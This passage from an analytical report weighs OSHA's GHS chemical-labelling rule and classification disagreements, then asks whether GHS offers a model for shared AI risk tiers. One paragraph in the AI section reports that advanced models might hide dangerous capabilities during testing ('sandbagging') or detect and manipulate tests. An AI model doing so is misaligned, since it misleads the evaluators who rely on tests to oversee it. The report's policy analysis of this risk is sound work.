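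About 89% of the cost forecast in 2012 is for the transition, and the rest is for ink and label stock. The forecast leaves out most of the cost of keeping up with the GHS, because it makes no allowance for later editions, which the UN publishes every two years. OSHA revised its rule again in 2024, with a separate economic analysis.

### Who paid and who gained

Large exporters had less left to pay than small companies. For a company with fewer than 100 employees, OSHA assumed seven hours of professional time per product at $66 an hour, or $462. For a company with 500 or more, it assumed three hours and usually $208 of software, or $406. These costs are similar, but three-quarters of the large companies had already made and paid for the change to sell in places such as Japan and the EU, compared with 1% of companies with fewer than 20 employees. Averaged over all products, including those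 that needed no more work, the remaining cost was about $99 per product for the large companies and $457 for the smallest.

These sums are small for most firms. The average small chemical producer would pay $544 a year, or 0.03% of its profits. Makers of chlorine and alkalis would pay the largest share of their profits, 4.3%, mainly because they print so many labels.

Some industries thought these figures were far too low. One trade association estimated that new labels and data sheets would cost 1,600 makers of cleaning products $575 million, twice what OSHA expected the whole country to spend on them. OSHA replied that some of the association's figures were unrealistically high, and it suspected that many companies had included work the old rule already required. The National Association of Chemical Distributors estimated that converting a data sheet would take 150 hours, compared with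 100 for an ordinary revision. If each of the 666,000 sheets that still needed work took those 50 extra hours instead of about five, the cost would rise by about $158 million a year. Even then, the forecast benefits would exceed the costs by nearly $400 million a year.

Employers outside manufacturing have a better complaint. They would bear $508 million of the $692 million in management costs, and they had millions of workers to train, but OSHA estimated time savings only for manufacturers. For a builder or a hospital, the forecast shows almost nothing but costs, apart from better health for its workers. The National Association of Home Builders told OSHA that the agency's assumption about productivity gains was false, and the forecast contains no evidence of such gains for builders.

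OSHA's main argument for making the system compulsory was also that those who pay for it are often not those who gain. A chemical company pays to write the data sheet, but a firefighter who needs it at a spill has no contract with the company and can't reward it for writing a clear one. OSHA compared the GHS to the rule about which side of the road to drive on, which helps only if everyone follows it. It therefore rejected voluntary adoption, partial adoption and an exemption for small firms, saying that each would lose much of the benefit. The argument is reasonable, but OSHA did not estimate the costs and benefits of any of these options.

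Some of the opposition was to a category that the United States added to the international system. An industry coalition quoted in RPC's *Reg Spotlight* (2012) supported unified labels but objected to this new category for "unclassified" hazards, which could include combustible dust. It warned that these provisions' burdens and uncertainties would outweigh the rule's benefits. OSHA kept the category under a slightly different name.

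### Where the 43 lives come from

OSHA forecast that the new labels and data sheets would prevent 43 deaths, 64 chronic illnesses, and 521 other injuries and illnesses a year. In one case the agency describes, a hospital employee could not find critical information on a data sheet during a xylene spill, and twelve people needed emergency treatment. The employee would have had a better chance of finding it on the new data sheets, which have 16 headings in a fixed order.

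The number itself comes from a much rougher calculation. When OSHA introduced its original hazard warning rules in 1983 and 1987, it predicted that they would prevent 4,260 deaths a year. In 2012 it assumed that the GHS would add 1% to the benefits of those rules, and 1% of 4,260 is 43. It derived the money value in the same way:

$36.7 billion × 1% = $367 million a year

Because this benefit would begin only after a four-year transition, the agency multiplied it by 0.68 to get a yearly equivalent of $250 million.

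OSHA did not take the 1% from a study. It described the improvement as "very small and easily realized" and thought that anything from 0.5% to 5% would be reasonable, a range of 21 to 213 deaths prevented. It also applied the 1% to a forecast made before the original rules took effect, not to a count of lives they had saved. The agency had better evidence that the effect would be positive. Several studies had found that workers failed to understand about a third of the safety information on the old data sheets, and others had found that a standard format improved their comprehension.

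The forecast's timing is also doubtful, because it counts the full yearly benefit as soon as the transition ends. Prevented deaths account for about 96% of the health benefit, at the agency's value of $8.7 million per life. The agency itself says that chronic disease kills far more people exposed to chemicals at work than accidents do, and such diseases can take many years to appear. A worker who avoids a carcinogen in 2016 because of a better label might otherwise have died in 2040.

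### Six hours a week

Most of the forecast benefit comes from saved working time, not better health. OSHA expected a common layout for data sheets to save 15% of working time, or six hours in a 40-hour week, for the 49,486 logistics workers in manufacturing who receive chemicals, file the sheets and arrange storage. At $45.17 an hour, that time is worth about $671 million a year once the transition is over. It makes up 60% of all forecast benefits after the adjustment for the delay.

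The 15% figure came from a contractor that interviewed hazardous-materials professionals at "more than a dozen" establishments. Some time saving is very likely, since these workers spend much of their time finding information in documents that used to come in several formats. But six hours a week is a lot to expect from a new layout, and interviews at a dozen or so establishments are weak evidence for a figure applied to nearly 50,000 people.

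OSHA tested its forecast by changing one assumption at a time, and the benefits exceeded the costs in every test. If two assumptions are wrong at once, the benefits may not exceed the costs. The $556 million and $241 million in this table are OSHA's own results. The other three figures follow from its numbers, and the last two rows combine changes that OSHA considered only separately.

| Assumption | Yearly benefits minus costs |
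|---|---|
| Central forecast | $556 million |
| No health benefit | $306 million |
| Logistics and safety staff save a third as much time as forecast | $241 million |
| Both of these changes | –$9 million |
| Both, but training each new employee takes half an hour less | $276 million |

The last row includes a saving from shorter training, which one witness had suggested would be possible once all labels looked alike. OSHA left this saving out of its central forecast because it had little data. The rule probably repaid its cost, but benefits of nearly four times the cost are much more than the evidence can support.

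The yearly figures also don't show how long employers would wait to recover their costs. ISHN's *Five myths about OSHA's new hazard communication regulation* disputed the claim that the rule would save employers $2.5 billion over five years. That sum is five times the annualized productivity gains of $507 million. But under OSHA's schedule, employers would spend the $2.1 billion in the first four years and save nothing until the fifth, when they would save about $750 million. They would still be almost $1.4 billion behind after five years and would break even after about seven.

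### What workers understood afterwards

Surveys show how well workers understand the symbols on chemical bottles. *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* reports a test of 68 cleaners at four hospitals in Tehran in August 2022. *Comparison of Health Complaints, Occupational Risks, and Occupational Health Practices* includes a similar test of 608 healthcare workers.

| Symbol | Hospital cleaners who understood it | Healthcare workers who understood it |
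|---|---|---|
| Flammable | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Toxic | 77.9% | About half |
| Explosive | 70.6% | About half |
| Oxidizing (can make a fire worse) | 51.5% | 17.3% |
| Gas under pressure | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| Irritant | 25.0% | 7.9% |

Only two of the eleven signs shown to the cleaners met an American standard for safety symbols, which requires 85% of people to understand a sign. The results also varied widely between hospitals. At one, every cleaner recognised the explosion symbol, while at another only a third did.

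South African workers did no better in a study described in *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall*. Only three of twelve warning symbols were understood by more than half of them: the skull and crossbones (81%), the flame (61%) and the explosion (54%).

People seem to recognise symbols that look like the danger, such as a flame or a skull. The exclamation mark used for irritants could mean almost anything. It also marks the milder poisons in acute toxicity Category 4, and many of the people in these surveys would see that something was wrong with such a substance without knowing what. The label also says "Harmful if swallowed", but that helps only those who can read the language.

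Among the 608 healthcare workers, those with safety training knew the symbols significantly better, while profession made no difference. This fits OSHA's decision to count training as the largest cost, and suggests that countries that adopt the labels without funding training will get much less from them.

These surveys cannot show whether the GHS improved on the old system, because each covers only one point in time. A worker who recognises six symbols today might have recognised four under the old system, or seven. The surveys do show that a symbol can be the same everywhere and still mean little to the people it is supposed to protect.

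### Data sheets, injuries and trade

A data sheet can follow the standard layout and still be wrong. *NanoSafe III*, a guide to working safely with nanomaterials (materials made of extremely small particles), cites a review of 67 data sheets for commercial nanomaterials that Eastlake and colleagues carried out after the 2012 rule. They judged 36% of the sheets unreliable and another 36% only partly reliable. Suppliers often copy the sheet for the ordinary form of a material, although very small particles of it can behave differently. Nanomaterials are an unusually hard case, so the error rate for common solvents could be much lower. Still, the problem follows from how the system works, because companies classify their own products and the GHS does not require them to produce missing data.

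Injury statistics would be the most direct test of OSHA's forecast, but the predicted effect is so small that it would be very hard to find in them. The 521 injuries and illnesses OSHA expected to prevent each year equal about 1% of the 55,400 chemical illnesses recorded in the United States in 2007. Recorded chemical injuries and illnesses had already fallen by 42% between 1992 and 2007, or more than 3% a year on average, before the country adopted the GHS. A further drop of 1% would be hard to distinguish from that trend. The predicted reduction of 43 deaths would be even harder to detect, because most deaths from workplace chemicals are never recorded as such. The main estimate of these deaths that OSHA used, for 1992, ranged from 46,900 to 73,700.

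Comparing countries is difficult too. An industry group for styrene, a chemical used to make plastics, suggested that OSHA look at injury rates in the EU, which had used a similar labelling system for decades. OSHA replied that the two systems differed in important ways, and that Europe and America also differ in how they collect statistics and in their other safety rules. These differences are real, and they would make a later study of the GHS just as hard.

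OSHA did not put a figure on the effect on trade, but expected it to resemble a small cut in trade barriers, with more exports and slightly lower prices. It also hoped that small firms deterred by the cost of meeting many countries' rules would start to export. Members of the Society of Chemical Manufacturers and Affiliates did not foresee significant savings for themselves, but the society accepted that companies doing business globally would benefit.

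The European figures give some idea of how much work companies repeat even under shared criteria. By January 2011, the EU's chemicals agency had received 3,114,835 notifications of how companies classified and labelled their substances. These covered 24,529 substances, an average of 127 notifications per substance.

A country with no labelling system of its own would probably get the most for its money. It can use criteria and symbols that others spent a decade negotiating, has no old labels to replace, and receives imported chemicals that may already carry GHS labels. But it still has to teach its workers what the symbols mean, and training was the largest cost in the American forecast.

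## How uniform is chemical classification today?

Roughly 80 countries apply the GHS, fewer than half of the UN's members. These countries agree much more on the criteria than on the resulting classifications. Even in the EU, where every company follows the same regulation, companies have reported conflicting classifications for about a fifth of substances.

### Who applies it

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) counts 83 countries that had adopted the GHS as of October 2021. UNECE's *Draft RCNYO statement for introduction of the report of the Secretary-General* (2025) gives a lower, less precise figure of "over 70 countries" that have adopted the system or are working on it. The lower figure probably doesn't mean that countries abandoned the GHS. Adoption is hard to define because a country can apply the system to workplaces but not to consumer products.

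There are even fewer separate rulebooks. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025), the EU's regulation applies in its 27 member states and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and Switzerland keeps its own law in line with it. If the count of 83 countries includes all of these, 31 of the 83 follow essentially the same text.

Governments originally hoped to have the GHS fully working by 2008, and their current target is 2030. UNITAR's *GHS Implementation Experiences and lessons learned* (2021) names Africa, the Middle East, Latin America and South Asia as the regions of most concern. *Study on the regulatory fitness of the legislative framework* (Postle, Clarke et al., 2017) found that adoption was concentrated among the main importers and exporters of chemicals, so coverage looks better when measured by trade than by number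 of countries.

Transport is the most uniform sector. The main international rules for sea, air, road, rail and inland waterways all adopted the relevant parts of the tenth edition for use from 2025. In other sectors, a government may have to amend many separate laws, often administered by different agencies.

### Different choices from the same book

The building blocks that the EU left out include acute toxicity Category 5, which covers the weakest poisons, and the mildest category of flammable liquids, which the United States uses.

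American workplace rules omit the GHS's environmental hazard classes. A drum of solvent that is very toxic to fish needs an environmental hazard symbol in the EU but not in an American factory. OSHA told Postle and colleagues that another agency regulates environmental hazards, and that it had chosen the parts of the GHS that matched its existing rule so as not to reduce protection. According to the UN secretariat for the GHS, countries with an older system generally try to stay close to it, while countries without one usually adopt the whole GHS.

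Some variation comes from the UN text itself, which offers a choice of limits for certain mixtures. For example, when a mixture contains an ingredient suspected of harming fertility or unborn children (Category 2 for reproductive toxicity), a country may classify the whole mixture once the ingredient reaches 0.1%, or only once it reaches 3%. A mixture containing 1% would carry the warning under the first limit but might not under the second. The UN text describes this choice as a compromise that is expected to affect few mixtures and to fade over time.

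Minimum label sizes also differ, sometimes by only a few millimetres. For packages of more than 3 and up to 50 litres, Postle and colleagues give a minimum of 74 × 105 mm in the EU and 75 × 100 mm in China. A label of exactly the minimum size in one place is too small in the other, but a 75 × 105 mm label satisfies both rules.

These differences are a nuisance, but a company can look them up. The differences may also have limited the savings from the GHS. Of 97 respondents to the same study's survey, 39% said their costs varied between export markets because countries had adopted different blocks, and 61% had seen no savings from wider adoption. Several countries were still in transition at the time, so the results may have improved since.

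### Different editions

Most countries can't keep up with the new editions the UN publishes every two years. The 2017 column below comes from Postle and colleagues. The recent column comes from the United Nations, except for the Japan entry, which comes from *Globally Harmonised System (GHS) by Country*, a guide by the consultancy H2Compliance.

| Country | Edition around 2017 | More recent edition |
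|---|---|---|
| United States (workplaces) | Third | Seventh, since 2024 |
| Australia (workplaces) | Third | Seventh, since 2023 |
| Canada (workplaces) | Fifth | Seventh, with parts of the eighth |
| Russia | Fourth | Seventh, for several national standards |
| Japan | Fourth | Sixth |

When the American rule took effect, it followed the seventh edition, three behind the one the UN had published in 2023. But the United States, Australia and Canada now largely share an edition, unlike in 2017. Exporters can deal more easily with three countries on the same old edition than with three that update promptly but at different times. H2Compliance also lists New Zealand on the seventh edition and South Korea on the fourth.

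The edition a country uses can greatly affect how a particular chemical is classified. The eleventh, from September 2025, has criteria for chemicals that contribute to global warming. A country that adopted these criteria would place a refrigerant gas that meets them in an environmental hazard class. A country on the seventh edition would have no such class, even if it had adopted every available block. GHS Pictograms' *UN GHS Rev 11 Changes* (2026), an anonymous online guide, reports that the eleventh edition was not yet binding in any major jurisdiction in May 2026.

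### When companies disagree

Companies can also classify the same substance differently under identical rules. The best evidence is the EU's public inventory, where companies report how they classify their hazardous substances. In 2021 it covered 205,900 substances, 78.4% of which had a single classification.

This can overstate agreement, because a substance reported by only one company cannot show disagreement. The European Commission (2022) found that the 21.6% of substances with more than one classification accounted for 68.9% of all notifications. On average, each had about eight times as many notifications as the other substances. Disagreement is most common among substances that many companies sell, which workers and customers are also most likely to encounter.

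This does not mean that 68.9% of notifications are wrong. Most companies may agree on a disputed substance while a few differ, and some differences are justified. One supplier's product may contain a hazardous impurity that another's does not, or one may sell a powder and the other a solution. Companies may also have different test data, or read the same data differently.

Other companies make mistakes, and the inventory does not reliably distinguish errors from legitimate differences. DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers, warns that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) does not verify the entries. The agency lacks the staff to check them by hand and relies on software to catch obvious inconsistencies.

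Inspections suggest that mistakes are common. ECHA's *44 % of hazardous mixtures not compliant with classification and labelling obligations* (2019) reports the results of an EU-wide check. The inspectors did not choose a representative sample, so the rate for the whole market could be quite different. The 44% also includes labelling faults, which can occur even when a mixture is classified correctly.

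### When governments disagree

Some governments publish their own lists of classified chemicals, and these lists also differ. *Classified Chemicals in Accordance with the Globally Harmonized System* (Yazid, Goh and Mokhtar, 2020) compares the lists of the EU, Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand for three long-term health hazards. It uses Malaysia's list as the reference because that list was the shortest, with 229 chemicals.

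| Hazard | Chemicals compared | Same result on all four lists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 143 | 77 (54%) |
| Inheritable genetic damage | 146 | 96 (66%) |
| Harm to reproduction | 145 | 53 (37%) |

The real rate of disagreement is probably lower, because the comparison kept chemicals that were missing from one or more of the other lists. Some mismatches are therefore missing entries rather than conflicting judgements. A single country can also lower the rate of agreement. For harm to reproduction, Malaysia, the EU and New Zealand agreed on another 52 chemicals for which Japan's list did not match. Without Japan, the lists agree on 105 of the 145 chemicals, or 72%.

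Some conflicts are real, though. Formaldehyde is widely used and thoroughly studied, but Malaysia gave it a different cancer classification from the one shared by the EU, Japan and New Zealand.

### What reduces disagreement, and how long it takes

Copying another country's list is the quickest way to align classifications. Malaysia's results matched the EU's for at least 98% of the chemicals in each of the three classes, and Yazid and colleagues suspect that Malaysia, with limited technical resources, had drawn on foreign lists. Copying saves years of expert work, but it makes the match poor evidence that two groups of experts would reach the same answer independently. A copied list can also go out of date. Malaysia's list dated from 2014 and the EU's from 2017, which might explain a case like formaldehyde.

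Binding official classifications are more dependable. In the EU, an official classification replaces the company's own for the hazard classes it covers (Vincent, 2026, *Compare the hazard classes common to the harmonized classification and self-classification*). Companies must still assess the other hazards themselves. An official classification therefore ends legitimate disagreement about, say, whether a substance causes cancer, but may leave companies to disagree about whether it irritates the skin.

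The drawback is that the process is slow. ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee has up to 18 months to give an opinion on a proposal, and the Commission must then write the result into law. The EU list that Yazid and colleagues used had 4,251 entries, equal to about 2% of the substances in the inventory in 2021. Official assessments under a separate EU law have been slower still. Since 2008, authorities had confirmed only 67 substances as endocrine disruptors or as certain kinds of persistent chemical, or about five a year. At that rate, the other 1,113 substances under assessment would take more than two centuries.

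Asking companies to explain their differences is much faster. The European Commission estimated that a justification would take five minutes per notification and cost all companies together at most €1.8 million. Making companies review every notification every two years, which the Commission also considered, would cost about €343 million over 20 years, mostly because corrected classifications lead to new labels. That figure already subtracts the time saved by people who use the inventory. But a company can explain a difference only if it knows how the others reached their results, and often it does not.

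The Commission's 2022 proposal included some of the less demanding measures. According to a European Parliament summary, companies would have to give reasons for departing from the most severe classification and update old entries, and the inventory would show the companies' names.

It isn't clear how much disagreement has fallen. ECHA concluded in 2021 that the situation had improved, and the European Commission contrasts the 2021 figures with a 2017 finding that 59% of companies had multiple classifications for a single substance. But the 2017 figure is a share of companies and the 2021 figures are shares of substances, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much disagreement has fallen.

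A worldwide list would deal with disagreements between governments as well as companies. The GHS has no such list, although transport has one that is mandatory worldwide and covers the most commonly shipped dangerous goods. In 2008 UNITAR showed the UN sub-committee that four existing lists classified toluene, a common solvent, differently. The sub-committee began discussing a shared list in 2009, and by 2017 most experts and industry representatives supported a non-binding one. At a session in 2018, "no discussion took place" under that agenda item, and there was still no list when Yazid and colleagues published their study in 2020.

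The delay is understandable. The UN secretariat told Postle and colleagues that countries would first have to agree on which chemicals to include, who would classify them, how to settle conflicting results, who would update the list and whether it would be binding. The sub-committee also has little time. It normally meets twice a year, and a UN cash shortage postponed its December 2025 session to July 2026, according to The Compliance Center (2025).

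### The EU's extra classes

In 2023 the EU added hazard classes that are not in the GHS. Some cover endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones. The others cover chemicals that break down very slowly and either build up in living things or travel easily through water. A chemical whose only hazard is that it contaminates drinking water for decades may therefore need a warning in the EU but not elsewhere.

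The European Commission argued that case-by-case assessment was missing most of these substances. ECHA estimated that at least 1,650 could have one of the properties, although it considered the number very uncertain. The Commission also worried that different national criteria would make trade within the EU harder. France had already adopted a decree on identifying endocrine disruptors, and other member states were acting too. The EU departed from the global system partly to prevent these national differences.

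Arguably, this is how a shared system should work. The new classes do not alter the old ones, and companies elsewhere can keep using the common criteria. The extra classes could also spread. The UN secretariat has observed that when a large trading power implements the GHS, its partners tend to do so in a similar way, and Ukraine's 2024 regulation already follows the EU's. The UN's new criteria for global warming show that the GHS itself can grow to cover hazards its founders left out.

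The EU's new classes could also be a sign that the system is starting to break up. Unlike the GHS's own building blocks, they have no globally agreed criteria. If Japan or the United States wrote its own definition of an endocrine disruptor, the same chemical could be classified as hazardous in one market but not in another, which is the problem the GHS was meant to solve. Exporters already have to work out which of their products need the extra European warnings.

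The first reading fits the evidence better so far, because the EU has added to the common core without changing it. That could change if the UN later adopts different criteria for the same hazards. The EU would then have to rewrite rules that its companies had already paid to follow, or keep definitions that differ from the global ones.

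## Is an AI model enough like a chemical for the comparison to hold?

The comparison holds only in part. A tester can grade an AI model's capabilities without knowing who will use it, much as a toxicologist can grade a poison without knowing where it will be stored. This similarity supports a shared scale for capabilities. Most of the differences, however, weaken the case for aligning whole tiers. AI has no equivalent of an agreed toxicity test, models change after testers have graded them, and a high grade can burden a developer far more than a new label would.

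Several authors have compared AI with chemicals, but they mostly discuss weapons treaties, registration laws and industry codes. The point-by-point comparison with the GHS is therefore largely an inference from how the two systems work.

### What others have compared

Chemicals are not the usual model for AI rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance as the high-risk sectors that researchers draw on when studying domestic AI safety rules. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched for precedents more systematically and scored US agencies on five measures. The Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates pollutants and many chemicals, scored nearly twice as high as the runner-up, the Federal Reserve. They warn that the scores are a guide to what to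 study, not an endorsement. Three of the measures count words in regulations, and regulations can mention risk assessment often without preventing much harm.

Work on treaties has focused on inspection. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors can visit any of its 193 member states. They conclude that verification is essential, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections and a secret Soviet programme went undetected under it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the chemical treaty as a model for controlling computing power, because precursor chemicals and AI infrastructure both have legitimate uses. Unlike the GHS, these treaties try to stop a dangerous activity.

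*Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* (2020), a blog post presented as a thought experiment, starts from REACH, the EU law that requires companies to register chemicals and supply safety data. It describes how makers of systems such as facial recognition could register them, test them by agreed methods and share the costs. It acknowledges that this would work best for systems with similar data requirements, and that there may be few of these.

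The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI to asbestos and PFAS (a group of very persistent industrial chemicals), which companies adopted widely before anyone fully understood the harm. If the comparison is right, it shows a limit of any hazard scale, which can only grade dangers that somebody has thought to look for.

Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)* contains the most detailed comparison. It studies the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme and ends with lessons for AI standards. It is part of a collection of several dozen case studies meant to inform work on AI rules. *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards* introduces the collection.

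### Tests that everyone accepts

The GHS negotiators started with a working system of measurement. In 1981, eight years before India's resolution started the project, OECD governments agreed to accept one another's chemical safety data. For the data to be accepted, the laboratory must have followed shared test guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on how to run and record studies, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021). The system now covers 38 member countries and seven others, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*. The negotiators could therefore debate where to draw the line between "toxic" and "harmful" without first having to agree on how to test for toxicity.

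AI developers have nothing comparable. Written biology tests no longer distinguish the best models from one another, and results on simulated networks depend on how many attempts and tokens a model gets. In a 2024 revision, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one. In the same revision, it judged the science too immature to predict exactly how large a safety buffer to leave below a threshold.

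Unlike a rat exposed to a poison, an AI model might also be able to fake its response to a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that advanced systems might hide dangerous capabilities, a behavior researchers call "sandbagging". Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard for preventing sabotage by AI but doesn't guarantee it, because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

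*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for how companies report their tests for chemical and biological misuse. This would fill part of the role that Good Laboratory Practice has for chemicals. But two companies could report different tests in full and still have no common measurement. The proposal calls the standard "evolving" because the science of evaluation is still developing.

This is probably the difference that most weakens the case for aligning AI tiers. Even with decades of agreed tests, companies in the EU have reported conflicting classifications for about a fifth of substances. AI developers who shared only wording and cut-offs would presumably disagree more often.

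### A grade that goes out of date

Aniline is as poisonous today as it was a century ago, although its classification may change if someone runs a better study or regulators move a cut-off. A model, however, can gain abilities through further training or better tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that improved "scaffolding", the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, may require new safeguards even if the model has not changed.

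Regulators don't need a new LD50 for a chemical such as aniline every six months, but Anthropic has had to decide how long an assessment of a model remains valid. Its 2024 policy required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. The interval had been three months, but this pushed teams to prioritize the frequency of testing over its quality.

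An AI product may be more like a chemical mixture than a single substance, with the model as one ingredient and its tools and filters as others. AI developers have no equivalent of the GHS formulas for mixtures, so they have to test a model together with tools such as a web browser and a program that runs code.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. Regulators could still ask those developers to grade their models, but the grades would not determine which companies had duties.

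AI grades are in one way easier to correct than chemical ones. A developer that learns its hosted model belongs in a higher tier can add safeguards for every user at once, while a chemical company can't remotely relabel the drums in its customers' warehouses. The developer loses this advantage if it has published the weights. Still, models change, which weakens the case for a permanent shared grade. A grade with a date, a model version and a list of tools would be more useful.

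### Hazard without exposure

The GHS grades hazard alone, while some AI scales also count safeguards or how people use a model. But an AI model's capability can also be measured on its own, as AISI did when it switched off Astra's cyber safeguards before testing it. This similarity strengthens the case for aligning capability thresholds.

A hazard grade is a weaker guide to likely harm for AI than for chemicals, though. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts a chemical spill, which is closely linked to harm, with AI risks that may be tied to capabilities or areas of knowledge. A toxic gas harms anyone who breathes enough of it, but a model that can plan a cyberattack does no damage until someone misuses it or it acts on its own.

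*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, already grades AI "hazards" using categories of harmful content that were not designed to assess "the risk of actual harm". MLCommons intends it as a baseline for all models in all regions and expects some companies to be stricter. But like xAI's limit on restricted queries, the benchmark partly measures how well a system refuses, which is closer to testing a chemical's container than the chemical itself.

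Hazard grades also avoid arguments about baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that mature industries usually judge risk against a stable baseline. In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers increasingly measure how much risk a model adds relative to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. Grading a chemical by its LD50 involves no such comparison, so a substance at 257 mg/kg stays in Category 3 however toxic competing products are.

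*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five company frameworks with international risk standards and recommends linking AI thresholds explicitly to severity and likelihood, so that levels can be compared. This would make a tier more informative about danger, but it would bring back the estimates of exposure that the GHS leaves out. Those estimates are still very rough for AI, so companies could probably agree on capabilities sooner.

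Shared hazard grades can also support several scales. *MolSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for molecules designed by AI, sorts 68 GHS hazard statements into five levels of its own. Its top level includes both fatal poisons and explosives, although the GHS does not rank these hazards against each other. Someone who disagreed with this grouping could regroup the same statements without reclassifying any chemicals. AI regulators could similarly build different tiers from shared capability findings.

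### Many chemicals, few developers

The OECD estimates that about 1,000 new chemicals enter the market each year, and that countries' acceptance of one another's test data saves around €309 million annually. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* explains that several countries make or trade the same chemicals, so different national rules can lead companies and governments to repeat each other's work. Claude differs from these chemicals in that only one company, Anthropic, develops it.

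Total savings depend heavily on the number of products. If all of the OECD's savings came from new chemicals, they would average €309,000 per chemical. At that rate, the savings for 40 new frontier models a year would be roughly €12 million. The real figure could be quite different, because AI tests have different costs. The OECD's savings also come from shared test data, so they are not evidence that shared tiers would save the same amount.

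AI tiers also have fewer readers than chemical labels, which tens of millions of workers in the United States alone have to understand. The main readers of AI tiers are regulators, testers and business customers, so the savings from a common format would probably be smaller.

On the other hand, a small number of developers should find it easier to negotiate. They may also have a reason to cooperate besides saving money, which is to protect the industry's reputation. Von Knebel describes how chemical companies joined Responsible Care after accidents such as the 1984 Bhopal disaster had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Dow found that people living more than six kilometres from its Canadian plants judged it by their view of the industry, however well it ran its own plants. A serious accident at one AI company could damage its competitors' reputations in the same way.

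But von Knebel doubts that AI developers have as much to gain from changing together, because power is concentrated in a few laboratories. Von Knebel suggests focusing on the most influential of these. This concentration weakens the financial case for alignment but makes an agreement more practical.

### Thirteen years or a few weeks

The GHS took thirteen and a half years to go from India's resolution to adoption. If a shared system of AI risk tiers took as long, counting from Anthropic's first policy in September 2023, it would be adopted in early 2037. In 2026, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in 134 days.

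| Version | Effective date | Change to the capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Complete rewrite of the policy |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Revised the test for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April | None listed |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the test for automated research again |

Three of the four updates after the rewrite changed a threshold, but none lists a change to the one for known chemical and biological weapons. The leading companies' wording is also most alike in that area. Some thresholds may therefore be stable enough to share while others are still changing.

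Ordinary standards bodies would struggle to keep up with the rest. Ziosi and colleagues note that the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years. Even in the chemical industry, a trade association let Responsible Care "go stale" in the late 1990s, according to an official quoted by von Knebel.

von Knebel takes some hope from the programme's later reforms, which suggest that a weak early standard need not stay weak. American companies at first rated their own progress on a six-point scale. The association made independent certification compulsory in 2003, about fifteen years after the programme reached the United States. The example shows that a voluntary standard can become stricter, but AI developers and regulators could hardly wait that long.

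A slower process would have the advantage of stopping a company from quietly raising a shared threshold just before its own model reached it. This matters because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. The difference in pace is therefore a reason to fix a few thresholds that companies would otherwise be tempted to move, rather than standardize every detail.

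### What a grade costs

A GHS category mainly determines what goes on a label and data sheet, and OSHA put the average cost of changing these at under $500 per product. An AI tier can delay a release, which could cost far more. For example, a hypothetical model that would earn $10 million a day would lose $250 million in revenue if its release were delayed by 25 days. A developer facing a loss anywhere near that size would have far more reason than a chemical manufacturer to dispute a tier, or to prefer a test that its model would not trigger.

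Chemical companies have also fought rules that covered more than labels, such as the 1976 US Toxic Substances Control Act, which concerned control of the chemicals themselves. In *What REACH can teach us about TSCA*, O'Reilly (2017) recalls helping to negotiate the act on behalf of industry, whose advocates "won the key arguments". One negotiator's account of one law is consistent with the idea that heavier consequences cause more resistance, but doesn't prove it.

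The chemical industry does have tiers with costly consequences. The Security Code, which the American industry added to Responsible Care in 2001, sorts sites into four tiers. As von Knebel explains, a company adds up scores for the difficulty of an attack, its severity and the site's attractiveness as a target. The highest-risk sites get a detailed security assessment first and need stronger protection. An industry representative told the US Senate that members had invested more than $17 billion in security under the code.

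The code's site tiers are a closer parallel to AI tiers than GHS categories are, because they take attackers into account and determine safeguards. A site near a city could be in a higher tier than a remote site with the same chemical, just as the conditions of a model's release can affect its risk. The code strengthens the case that companies can share tiers even when the consequences are expensive.

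The wider programme, Responsible Care, has a less encouraging record. By the early 2000s, it had not expelled any company for breaking its rules. One study that von Knebel cites found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants owned by other companies. The study covered 1988 to 2001, before certification became compulsory, and did not establish a clear cause. The finding is still a reason not to treat membership of a shared scheme as evidence of safety.

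AI companies could try to avoid disputes as the GHS did, by agreeing on grades and leaving each country or company to decide the consequences. This might make agreement easier, but developers would still have an incentive to dispute a grade, because a regulator could later use it to delay a model's release.

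## What ways of aligning AI risk tiers are proposed, and what is said against them?

Proposals for aligning AI risk tiers range from a template that companies can fill in to a federal law that would override state laws. Most of the proposals with political backing in December 2026 would align procedures, such as who tests a model and how soon a company must report an accident. Only a few would make different companies put equally dangerous models in the same tier.

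### What supporters want from alignment

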